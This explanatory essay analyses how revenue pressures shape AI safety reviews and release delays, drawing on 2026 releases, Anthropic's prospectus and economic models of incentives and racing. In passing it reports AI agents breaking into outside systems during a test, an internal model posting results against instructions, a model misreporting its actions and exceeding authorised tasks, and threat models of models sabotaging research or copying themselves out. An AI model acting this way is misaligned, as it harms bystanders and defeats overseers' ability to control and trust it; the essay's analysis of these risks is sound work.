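# Revenue incentives and safety review in AI deployment decisions

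## What is decided when an AI release waits for safety review?

A deployment decision is a company's choice of whether, when and to whom to make a new artificial intelligence model available. It covers release to the public or selected customers, as well as internal deployment, in which the company uses the model itself. Developers first require the model to pass a safety review, which consists of tests, expert judgements and sign-offs. Most of the debate concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability so far, such as those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. Developers write most of their own review rules and usually judge for themselves whether a model has met them. While a release waits for review, the developer forgoes income from a model it has already paid to build.

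### From training to general release

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is a convenient case to study because the company delayed it at several stages and published its reasons.

Training produces a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. In one phase, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and training adjusts the weights towards whatever scored well. In July 2026 OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform on which people share AI models. Although Astra had no part in the break-in, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks, as it explained in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It also held back its largest planned run until 28 August. A developer can halt training at any time, but it loses time by doing so. Halting does not remove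 the risk from training already done because somebody can steal the weights once they exist, as METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, points out in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*.

Capability tests then establish what the model can do, and the results determine OpenAI's obligations under its *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks. OpenAI may not deploy a model with "High" capability until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. A model with "Critical" capability also needs safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. OpenAI concluded on 7 August that Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity, and had decided that it was by 1 September, when the company published *Path to Astra* (2026). In one test, built around 20 recently disclosed flaws in a browser component, Astra found and exploited two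 previously unknown ones. At this point the company can still cancel any form of release.

Developers also give outside testers access to models and can withdraw it. The tests may not produce a clear pass or fail. Before Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it ran a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding faults. In more than 1,000 hours of work, participants found no universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a whole class of forbidden behaviour. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, made progress towards one during a brief period of testing. Anthropic reported both results on the day it launched the model.

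Developers base safeguards on the test results. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful requests more reliably and added automatic monitors that can stop its work. On OpenAI's own set of attempts to trick a model into helping with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. A developer can tighten or loosen these safeguards at any time, even after release, as long as the model runs on computers the developer controls.

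OpenAI's staff could use Astra widely as a coding agent only after it had passed alignment tests, which check whether it behaves as its developers intend, and after an initial period of restricted use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) adds that the company paused internal work that did not yet comply with the new safeguards. OpenAI can easily revoke staff access, but the effects of what the model has already done may be harder to reverse. Earlier in 2026, another internal OpenAI model posted a research result on a public website against instructions. The company soon closed the post, but OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) records that other people had already built on the result.

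OpenAI released Astra in stages. A limited set of organisations got access on 3 September, and paying ChatGPT customers and outside developers were to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Only a small group of testers got Astra's strongest cybersecurity capabilities.

Even general release is partly reversible. On 12 June 2026, three days after the launch of Fable 5, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from that model and its less restricted version, Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check nationalities in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone that day, as it announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 came back on 1 July. This kind of recall works only because customers access the model over the internet. If Anthropic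 had published the weights for download, no order could have recalled the copies on machines it did not control.

### Releasing part of a model

A company usually has options between releasing a model to everyone and withholding it. It can limit who uses the model, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. That model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without help, so Anthropic offered it only to organisations that maintain important software, for defensive work. The *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* states in a footnote that the company's formal safety policy did not require this restriction.

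A company can also sell one model in two forms. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights. In Fable 5, smaller AI systems called classifiers watch for requests about hacking, biology or chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities into a rival. They pass such requests to an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and notify the user. Mythos 5 goes to vetted partners with some of those safeguards lifted. OpenAI's Astra refuses a wider range of cybersecurity requests from accounts that the company considers risky. A developer can also offer a model over the internet while keeping the weights to itself, so that it can still shut the model off.

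Releasing a model with safeguards that restrict some uses changes the commercial incentives. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) observed that Anthropic released a public version less than three months after judging that no existing safeguards were sufficient. Anthropic wrote that it had set its classifiers cautiously so that it could launch both safely and quickly, and it accepted that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. In its early figures, the classifiers intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions, so most customers got nearly the full product. A company that can sell nearly the full product has much less reason to cut a review short. It also has less reason to withhold the model altogether, which makes safety depend on whether the safeguards work.

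### False approval and false delay

One of the two ways a review can go wrong is a false approval, the release of a system that a sound review would have held back. The internal OpenAI model that posted its result in public is a small example. OpenAI's existing tests had not captured how it would behave over long tasks. After staff began using it, the company had to pause access, write new tests based on the failures and strengthen the safeguards before restoring limited use. OpenAI draws a favourable lesson from the episode, which is partly fair because few people had access, monitors were running, and the mistake did little harm. In a public launch, the same mistake would have reached far more people before anyone could react.

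A false delay holds back a system that was safe enough to release, so its benefits arrive late. It can still have been the right decision given what people knew. In 2019 OpenAI feared misuse of its text generator GPT-2, so it first published only a reduced version and withheld the full weights for months. The blogger thezvi recalls in *Claude Mythos* that GPT-2 turned out to be harmless, but adds that the worry was reasonable at the time.

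With a given set of tests, a developer can usually make one error rarer only by making the other more common. Anthropic's classifiers involve the same trade-off for individual requests. They block requests that look harmful and, as a "safety margin", some that are probably innocent, because some harmful requests resemble innocent ones. After the June suspension, Anthropic trained a new classifier that stops the jailbreak at issue in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that the new classifier also interrupts ordinary coding and debugging more often. Better tests can reduce both errors, but building them takes time and so adds to the delay.

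The public sees false approvals more readily than false delays. When a released system does damage, there is a victim, a date and a company that approved it, but the people a delayed safe system would have helped do not know who they are. Outsiders often cannot tell which error a company has avoided. OpenAI shelved its GPT-6.1 Astra model shortly before its planned launch in October 2026. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that in internal tests the model had sometimes misreported its own actions and gone beyond the tasks it was authorised to do. The decision looks sound on that description, but outsiders cannot say what a release would have done because the model has not been widely used outside the company.

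Withdrawing a product that people already use is an exception, since the customers notice. Anthropic argued that the June suspension of Fable 5 was a mistake, reporting that every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could reproduce the one actual attack demonstration in the government's evidence. This evidence is specific, but it comes from the company that was losing the sales, and the government lifted its controls only after Anthropic had worked with it on the new classifier. Inside a company, too, the losses from a delay may well be more visible than the harm it prevented, because the finance department can put a figure on a late launch but the prevented harm never appears in its accounts.

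Much of the harm also falls on people who never bought anything, which economists call an externality. If a criminal uses a model to break into a hospital's computers, the hospital is harmed even though it isn't the customer. A model can also harm outsiders without anyone misusing it. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* lists places that OpenAI's agents had broken into, including Australia's public health insurance system, a volunteer-run service for distributing Ruby software and a German programming forum. Customers can stop paying for a product they find dangerous, but these organisations had no payment to withhold. Market pressure therefore protects them poorly, and a company that considers only its customers' reactions will underestimate the harm from a false approval.

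### Harm before release

METR's January 2025 argument starts from this difference between users and bystanders. Cars are crash-tested and medical devices go through clinical trials before sale because the main danger is to the user, and an unsold car hurts nobody. A powerful AI model can do harm before it is released, and METR describes three ways. Thieves could take the weights. Employees could misuse the model, for ideological or practical reasons, without anyone outside the company knowing it exists. Or the model could pursue goals its developers did not intend, during training or while staff are using it, for instance by sabotaging research or copying itself out of the company's computers. A check just before public release would come too late to prevent any of these.

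METR says testing before release is probably necessary, since it can prevent outside customers from misusing a model, but is insufficient alone. It proposes that companies shift effort earlier by forecasting what a model will be able to do before training it, testing for dangerous capabilities before staff use it widely, securing the weights, monitoring internal use, and telling the public about serious risks even from models that are not for sale.

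The events of 2026 most clearly confirmed the last of METR's three dangers. The Hugging Face break-in happened during testing, without a public launch. Both companies have since moved part of their review earlier. Anthropic had already delayed wide internal use of Mythos Preview in February 2026 for a 24-hour alignment review, its first such delay. OpenAI now requires one safety review before a model moves from research to internal deployment and another before it moves to external deployment. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes this procedure. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI went further, arguing that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

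An earlier check can still miss serious problems. According to hugobowne's summary of the system card in *Section 4a*, Anthropic's 24-hour review of Mythos Preview found no sign of coherent hidden goals but missed the most worrying behaviour, which surfaced only once staff were using the model under monitoring. OpenAI reasons from its own experience that no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything a model will do. Internal use therefore provides some of the better evidence about a model's dangers, although it also creates danger. The practical compromise is to begin with few users and close monitoring, then widen access as the evidence comes in. Commercial pressure also begins before the public launch, because a model that speeds up a company's own engineers is worth money as soon as they start using it. OpenAI reports that its stricter controls on research caused "great cost and delays".

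### Where money enters, and what evidence exists

Four groups can have a financial stake in these decisions. The company loses sales while it waits and may lose customers to a rival. The capability that most needs restricting can also be the one the company most wants to sell. Fortune (2026) reported that when OpenAI limited access to Astra's hacking abilities, it regarded sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical revenue stream. Its employees' pay, bonuses and shares may depend on launches. Reviewers may be paid by the company whose product they are judging, through a salary, a contract or a regulator's fee. Governments collect taxes from AI companies and data centres, so they may hesitate to slow them down.

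The evidence on how much this matters is uneven. Companies' own accounts are detailed and often candid about failures, but the companies choose what to publish. Journalists report facts that companies would have kept quiet, but they usually rely on unnamed or interested sources. Researchers can also compare companies' promises. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the written safety policies of 12 developers against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The best policy, Anthropic's, scored 34%, and the median was 18%. Many policies used phrases such as "may consider" for steps as serious as a pause in development, and left unclear who could veto a decision. These scores measure only the written policies, and a company's actual behavior may be better or worse.

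No experiment has randomly assigned AI companies to launch early or wait, or compared the models approved by safety reviewers paid a salary with those approved by reviewers paid a bonus. Comparison is difficult because there are few frontier developers, each release differs from the last, and nobody can observe the same model both released and withheld. The measured effects of money on safety judgements come from older industries with many more decisions to study, such as drug approval, credit rating and pollution auditing. How far these findings apply to AI depends on how closely an AI developer's position resembles that of a drug maker or a polluting factory.

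## What does a delay cost, and who pays?

A company that holds a model back can lose money because some sales come later, some customers go to rivals, computers it has already paid for may stand idle, and it has less time in the lead before a competitor catches up. Society's losses from a delay are different and often smaller. The best figures come from Anthropic, which had to disclose its finances before it sold shares to the public in November 2026. It filed its prospectus, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October and amended it in the following weeks.

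### What the company loses

Anthropic took in $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $1.3 billion a week, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). Delaying one model puts only part of that at risk, because customers can keep using the models already on sale. The delay postpones the extra business the new model would have brought. Most of that extra income would have gone towards research and other fixed costs, since serving customers is fairly cheap. In the first half of the year, Anthropic took in $16.28 billion and spent $2.4 billion on the computing that served its customers, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*.

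Anthropic loses more revenue when a delay drives a customer away than when the customer waits, and its customers can leave easily. About 80% of its revenue in that half-year came from businesses that pay by use, and many contracts let them cut back or quit with little or no notice. At the end of June, customers were contractually committed to only about $10.8 billion of future purchases, less than the company's revenue in that quarter alone. Customers who stay tend to spend far more over time. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that a group of customers who spent $100 a year earlier was now spending roughly $900, even though some had left.

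Some evidence suggests that customers respond to a weaker product. Anthropic's revenue grew 47% between the second and third quarters of 2026, down from about 145% the quarter before. thezvi attributes the slowdown largely to Anthropic's models falling behind OpenAI's in practical use. He also mentions problems over data retention with Fable and claims that demand dips in summer, so the slowdown can't be put down to model quality alone.

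The cost of idle computing is harder to estimate. AI companies reserve capacity years ahead, and Anthropic owes much of the money whether or not it uses the machines. Its minimum commitments include $114.5 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft. Published totals range from Kahn's $475 billion for cloud computing alone to the $900.9 billion in Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026), which includes leases and other purchases. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) cautions that an often-quoted estimate of $807 billion combines commitments with spending that may never happen. About half of Mint's figure is due by the end of 2030, an average of more than $100 billion a year, compared with annualized third-quarter revenue of about $68 billion.

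These commitments put pressure on Anthropic to grow, and the company told investors that it must "expand revenue rapidly" to meet them. But it held about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, so a delay costing a few billion dollars would not threaten its survival.

A delay doesn't increase the computing bill, which the company owes either way, but the company loses the use of the machines. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026) puts computing and infrastructure costs at $10 billion for the third quarter, or about $760 million a week. At those prices, that is the most the company could waste if all the machines sat idle for a week. The real loss should be far smaller, because a company short of capacity can give the machines other work. Anthropic was short of capacity and had bought $5 billion of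 it through short-term deals, which cost significantly more than long-term ones. An estimate of the cost of a delay should not include both the idle machines and the sales they would have produced.

The value of a lead depends on how long it lasts. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says that American frontier developers are usually a few months apart or less, and that they seldom lead Chinese developers by more than six to 12 months. A company three months ahead of its nearest rival would lose half its lead by waiting six weeks. It would also have to wait longer to use the model in its own research, which can slow the development of later models.

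Shareholders bear most of these losses, including employees who own shares. The cloud companies still collect their minimum payments, and rivals gain.

### What society loses

When a customer moves from Anthropic to OpenAI, OpenAI gains the sale that Anthropic loses. Economists call this a transfer, because money changes hands but nothing is destroyed. If a company loses $2 billion by waiting and a rival gains $1.5 billion of that as profit, society loses the other $0.5 billion, plus whatever users lose by using a model that suits them less well.

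A delay also deprives users of benefits, and the developer's accounts do not record all of these losses. Suppose a hospital would pay up to $10,000 for an analysis that a new model could do for $1,000. If the model is unavailable and nothing else can do the work, the hospital loses $9,000 of benefit, which does not appear in the developer's lost revenue. Most such benefits are only postponed, but some are lost permanently, as when a patient dies waiting for a treatment that the model would have helped to find.

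The size of these losses depends on what else is available. Users who can turn to last month's model, or to a rival's equally good one, lose only the difference in quality. Close competition therefore makes a delay more expensive for the company but less harmful to society, because customers can quickly switch to a rival. When a model can do something no other model can, its maker can delay with less risk of losing customers, but users have no substitute. A sale that moves to a rival is harmless to society only if the rival's model is about as safe. If the rival has skipped its own review, some of the risk moves with the sale.

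### A rule for when to wait

These costs have to be set against the harm that waiting might prevent. Let H be the size of the harm, Δp the fall in its probability if the company waits, s the share of the harm that the company would bear, and C the company's cost of delay. A company that considers only its own money waits if

s × Δp × H > C

In an invented example, a model has a 5% chance of causing $100 billion of harm, and more review would lower that chance to 2%. Waiting for the review would avoid $3 billion of expected harm but cost the company $2 billion. If the harm happened, the company would bear only 20% of it, through lawsuits and lost business. It therefore counts only $0.6 billion of the expected harm avoided, which is less than the cost of waiting, so it releases the model. It would wait only if it bore more than two thirds of the harm, because its share of the $3 billion would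 then exceed $2 billion.

Society should count all the harm, H, whoever bears it, and use its own cost of delay, D. Waiting is worthwhile for society if Δp × H > D. If D is also $2 billion, the release leaves society $1 billion worse off on average. Changing the inputs can reverse either answer. All the figures in this table are invented and in billions of dollars.

| Case | Expected harm avoided by waiting | Part the company counts | Company's cost | Society's cost | Company's choice | Better for society |
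|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 3.0 | 0.6 | 2.0 | 2.0 | Release | Wait |
| Review lowers the risk by only half a point | 0.5 | 0.1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | Release | Release |
| A cheap delay | 3.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | Wait | Wait |
| Users would gain a great deal | 3.0 | 0.6 | 2.0 | 5.0 | Release | Release |
| Users would gain a great deal, and the company bears 80% of the harm | 3.0 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 5.0 | Wait | Release |

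Releasing an AI system without further review is right for everyone when more review would change little, or when users would lose more from the delay than the review could save. In the second case, the company is liable for most of the harm but collects only part of the benefit, so it waits too long. Making companies pay for more of the harm they cause keeps them from releasing too early, but in such cases it can make them wait too long.

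Companies also have to decide how long to wait, and a review usually finds more in its early days than later. Suppose the first week of testing lowers the risk by 1.5 percentage points and each further week lowers it by half as much as the week before. With H still at $100 billion, the first three weeks avoid $1.5 billion, $0.75 billion and $0.375 billion of expected harm. If a week of delay costs the company $0.5 billion and society the same amount, two weeks of testing is best for society. The company counts only a fifth of the harm, so the first week is worth $0.3 billion to it, less than the week costs, and it does not test at all.

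The rule is hard to use. Sales forecasts give a rough value for C, but nobody can measure Δp with similar confidence, because it concerns rare events and tests that have not yet been run. Multiplying a probability by a sum of money also treats a small chance of catastrophe as equal to a certain, modest loss, which many people would reject.

The share s is also uncertain, but Anthropic's prospectus indicates some of the factors that affect it. Anthropic said that people could sue it over harm its models cause, as CBS News reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. It also warned that a serious incident at any frontier developer could bring public backlash and new regulation on the whole industry, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. In that case, Anthropic and its rivals would each bear part of the damage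 from the other's mistakes. The share is also limited because a company cannot pay out more than it has.

A company may choose to count harm that it would never have to pay for. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests with the interests of the people its conduct affects and with its stated public purpose. The law does not set how much weight each should get. In the invented example, a board would wait if it gave enough weight to outsiders' losses.

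### Learning by waiting and learning by use

How much a delay lowers the risk depends partly on what people learn in the meantime. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman model a new technology that makes many sectors more productive but may cause a disaster. The longer society goes without a disaster, the less likely one seems. If one does strike, some sectors that have adopted the technology may be unable to switch back.

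Adopting a technology early risks getting stuck with it if it proves harmful, while waiting preserves the option of doing without it. Acemoglu and Lensman find that gradual adoption is best, typically slow at first and then faster. They also find that if the possible damage is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, a technology that improves faster should spread more slowly, because society has more to lose from being stuck with it. Companies that do not bear all the damage adopt too soon. A uniform rule for every sector helps but generally does not produce the best outcome, since a use that is safe in one sector may be dangerous in another.

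In this model, society learns about harms as time passes, regardless of how many people use the technology. Joshua Gans challenged that assumption in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024). If people discover harms by using AI, slower adoption also slows learning. Faster adoption is then generally the better policy because it reveals problems sooner, and the case for it is stronger if society can reverse its decision.

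AI companies' experience partly supports both sides. Anthropic's 24-hour review of Claude Mythos Preview missed behaviour that staff discovered only by using the model, and Gans describes this kind of learning through use. But a company may learn of a problem too late, for instance after thieves have copied a model's weights. Gans's argument is therefore strongest for frequent, small and reversible harms, and Acemoglu and Lensman's for rare and lasting ones.

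Waiting can also reduce risk without anyone learning anything about the model, because a company can use the time to improve its security. Releasing a model sooner would do little to secure its weights against theft, so Gans's argument is weaker for this kind of delay. Anthropic gave this kind of reason for one of its delays in late 2026.

### Anthropic's two delays

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, Amodei described a later start to one model's training and a pause on the release of others. Scripps News distinguished between the two delays, but other news reports often confused them. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026), for example, described the six-week delay to training as a delay to a public release.

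Anthropic had planned to begin pretraining, the initial stage of training, on its next model in November. It put the start off until January, a delay of at least six weeks, so that it could first protect its weights better and do more work on the model's alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision and that the company would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, notes that the models already on sale remain available, so the delay does not immediately affect what customers can buy.

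The delay's cost would come later, if the new model reaches customers later than planned. A rough upper estimate assumes that new models were responsible for all of Anthropic's 47% growth in the third quarter, and that the delay left the company six weeks behind its previous growth path. At that rate of growth, each later quarter's revenue would be about 16% lower than without the delay, or $2.7 billion lower for a quarter the size of the third. The true cost is probably well below this, because Anthropic also grows by finding new customers and adding computing capacity, and it may make up some of the time in later stages of training.

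Anthropic is also giving up research time. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, it had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and related work and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders. A hundred people are only about 2% of its employees, but many come from the teams that build its models. It will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research meant to make future models more capable.

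The pause on general releases affects sales more directly. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had delayed some launches of new frontier models because its classifiers for detecting misuse were not yet good enough. The pause was to last until the classifiers improved, so its cost depends on how hard they are to improve. Anthropic had also limited internal deployment of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

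Better classifiers can cost money even after the launch. Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its $33.24 billion revenue in the first nine months of 2026 (about $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion) came from customers it later found to be breaking its rules. It continues to earn money from such customers while it investigates them, so catching them sooner would reduce its income. Society would lose much less than Anthropic, and would gain where those customers were doing harm.

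Anthropic disclosed to investors in its October prospectus that it had put off pretraining a new model by more than a month, and warned that such pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors, as NDTV reported in *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. Amodei claimed in the essay that Anthropic had "at many points" given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi accepts that the company sometimes does the right thing at a near-term cost, but adds that at other times it does not.

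### Can outsiders tell what it cost?

The cost of a delay is the difference between what a company did and what it would otherwise have done, and outsiders rarely see the original plan. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the November start date or will see training begin. Anthropic also decides for itself when the security work is good enough. Meanwhile, it kept releasing the products that bring in money. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 came out on 9 November, ten days before the company's shares began trading.

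A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one set of models and needed its computers for the later stages of their training anyway. In that case, the six weeks would be a normal gap between runs, and the delay would have cost almost nothing.

The objection about the start date is sound, but it does not show that the delay was invented. Tech Trenches itself believes that Anthropic moved something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The staff transfers, if they happened as described, took time away from research whatever the original date was. None of this shows whether the delay lasted the full six weeks.

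Anthropic's share price is an uncertain guide to how expensive investors thought the delays would be. The shares rose about 7% when the market opened on 30 November, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, and closed up 15.9% at $106.45, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Tech Trenches takes this as a sign that investors did not see six weeks as a cost, but also notes that MSCI, which compiles stock indexes, was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at the close that day. Funds that track those indexes had to buy the shares regardless of what Amodei had written.

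Other news could also have moved the price. Nolan reports that rumours of an Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption had circulated over the weekend. The pretraining delay had been public since 26 October, more than three weeks before the shares began trading, so investors had probably already taken it into account. That makes the rise on 30 November a poor guide to what they thought the delay would cost.

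## Why might a company that values safety release too early?

A company that counted all the harm its models might do would in principle wait as long as society wanted before releasing them. But its employees respond to their own pay, its competitors may not wait, and its customers may not pay for extra safety. Economists and other researchers have modelled each of these problems, and in their models safety work can fall short even when nobody intends harm.

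### When pay rewards the launch

It is easy to see whether a model launched on time, but much harder to see whether a safety team searched carefully for problems, because a team that searched hard and found nothing submits much the same report as one that barely searched. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies jobs that mix work an employer can measure with work it can't. When pay rewards the measurable part of such a job, effort moves away from the part that is hard to measure, which economists call the multitask problem.

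In their model, an employer pays a fixed wage plus a bonus proportional to measured output. The employee divides effort between tasks, and each extra unit of effort is more tiring than the last. The employee will also willingly do some work without a bonus.

Take an invented engineer who splits the week between launch work, L, and safety work, S. The engineer gets satisfaction worth 6 from each unit of either kind, and work on one task makes the other more tiring. If the company adds a bonus of b for each unit of launch work, the engineer carries on until a further unit of each costs as much in fatigue as it brings in:

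L + ½S = 6 + b

S + ½L = 6

Suppose a unit of launch work is worth 10 to the company and a unit of safety work is worth 30.

| Launch bonus | Launch effort | Safety effort | Total effort | Value to the company before pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 160 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 | 10 | 140 |
| 6 | 12 | 0 | 12 | 120 |

The bonus makes the engineer work harder, but the total value of the work to the company falls. Each extra unit of launch work brings in 10 but displaces half a unit of safety work, and that half unit is worth 15. The engineer cares about safety as much as before but has run out of energy for it. A fixed wage would be the better contract here even if the bonus cost the company nothing.

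Holmstrom and Milgrom give a general formula for the best bonus:

best bonus = (value of measured work − k × value of unmeasured work) ÷ (1 + risk term)

Here k is the amount of unmeasured work that each unit of measured work displaces. The risk term grows with the noise in the measurement and with the employee's dislike of uncertain pay. In the example, the numerator is 10 − 15, which is negative, so any launch bonus does harm. If safety work were worth less than 20 a unit, some bonus would be worthwhile. If the two kinds of work helped each other, for instance because the same software sped up both launching and testing, k would be negative and a launch bonus would increase safety work too.

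Holmstrom and Milgrom's starkest example is home renovation. Homeowners rarely offer builders a bonus for finishing on time, although delays can be miserable. They argue that this is because homeowners can't measure attention to detail. If the builder can shift effort freely between speed and care, even a tiny bonus for speed draws all of the effort away from care, so a fixed price is best. Commercial construction contracts often reward punctuality because commercial buyers can specify and check quality. An AI company is like the homeowner when its safety tests give no clear pass or fail, and more like the commercial buyer when a release must meet a demanding standard that staff can't easily game.

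Holmstrom and Milgrom also recommend putting the easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another, with strong bonuses only for the first job. An AI company could follow this advice by paying safety reviewers a fixed salary. The separation would help less if colleagues with launch bonuses could hurry the reviewers, or if the reviewers owned shares that rose in value with each release.

The theory fits what some businesses do. Fast-food franchisees keep at least 90% of their sales, while the managers of company-owned restaurants typically get no explicit bonus for sales or profit. The lack of a bonus may keep those managers from neglecting the restaurant's long-term value. But running a restaurant is very different from reviewing AI safety, and this evidence doesn't show how strongly a launch bonus would affect an AI engineer.

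### When rivals may not wait

Better pay would not remove the pressure from competitors. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Chance sets each team's capability between 0 and a maximum, μ. Each team then chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins.

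The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster. Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. A team doesn't mind who wins if e is 0, but finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. A small cut in safety improves a team's chance of winning, but the extra danger matters only if that team wins, which happens once in n races when there are n teams. Each team's best response to the others is then

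safety level = μ ÷ (e × n)

up to a maximum of 1. With more teams, each is less likely to be the one that causes the disaster, so it has less reason to be careful. The benefit of cutting corners doesn't shrink in the same way.

The table applies the formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derive for three states of knowledge, with μ at 1.5.

| Teams | Enmity | Disaster risk if nobody knows any capability | If each team knows only its own | If everyone knows everyone's |
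|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 5 | 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 40% | 58% | 54% |

Information raises the risk because a team that knows it is weak also knows it can win only by dropping precautions. When everyone's capability is public, the strongest team always wins, but its lead over the second team limits how many precautions it can take. At lower enmity, full information can be safer than private information, where each team knows only its own capability, as the last two rows show. Under private information, extra teams can also reduce the risk if capability matters far more than corner-cutting. With μ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1%, because the best of five teams is rarely weak enough to drop precautions.

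Enmity (e) can come from concern for safety, even without dislike. A company may badly want to win because it thinks its rivals would be careless with a powerful model, and this concern raises e and pushes the company to take more risk.

### Whether rivals can slow down together

Armstrong and colleagues let each team choose only once, but AI companies release models repeatedly and can react to each other, which makes mutual restraint possible. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that care only about profit and can speed up, slow down or pause at any time, while safety knowledge improves at a steady rate. Once the more advanced firm gets ahead of that knowledge, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible.

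In Fudenberg and Koh's model, whether rival firms race or keep pace with safety knowledge depends on the danger of racing, summarised as a single disaster rate. Let g be the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the fastest possible development speed, α the rate at which a firm's profit grows with its own progress, and β the rate at which it falls with its rival's. If the disaster rate is below (1 − g)(α − β), firms that start level with safety knowledge can't keep each other to its pace. If it is above (1 − g)α, unconditional racing is no longer a stable outcome. Between these two values, the firms may settle into either racing or keeping pace with safety knowledge.

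In a worked example, the disaster rate is 0.9, which falls in this middle range between the limits of 0.5 and 1. Two evenly matched firms would each earn about 16% more by pacing together than by racing forever. But if its rival will race regardless, a firm slightly ahead earns about 1.5% less by slowing down alone than by racing. Each firm then races because it expects the other to. Firms that cared about society's losses as well as their own would find it easier to pace.

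Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain, because a rival may learn of a company's internal progress only months later. If pacing means developing at half of full speed, a firm that secretly races for six months gains a lead worth three months of full-speed work before its rival can respond. When the danger is in the middle range, firms keep pacing themselves only if this delay is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with access similar to an employee's, could shorten the delay by reporting on internal progress.

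Information makes outcomes safer in Fudenberg and Koh's model, while in Armstrong and colleagues' model it usually makes them more dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues' teams can use what they know only to decide how much risk to take. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can also use it to detect a rival that speeds up, which is closer to the situation of companies that compete repeatedly.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, asks how much of the rush to develop AI comes from the prize for leading. He models three companies from when AI automates machine learning engineering until it surpasses human scientists in every field. If the companies race, this takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. A shared rule limiting the share of computing they devote to capability research would lengthen the period to 69 months and lower the chance to 6%.

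Gan calculates how much an extra month must lower the industry's accumulated hazard before a company accepts the delay. Under the common rule, the reduction must be at least 0.25 percentage points to make up for being paid a month later. A racing company requires about 8.3 points. It adds 0.5 points to the common threshold because it counts only a third of the danger it creates, and another 7.5 because a head start improves its odds of winning the prize.

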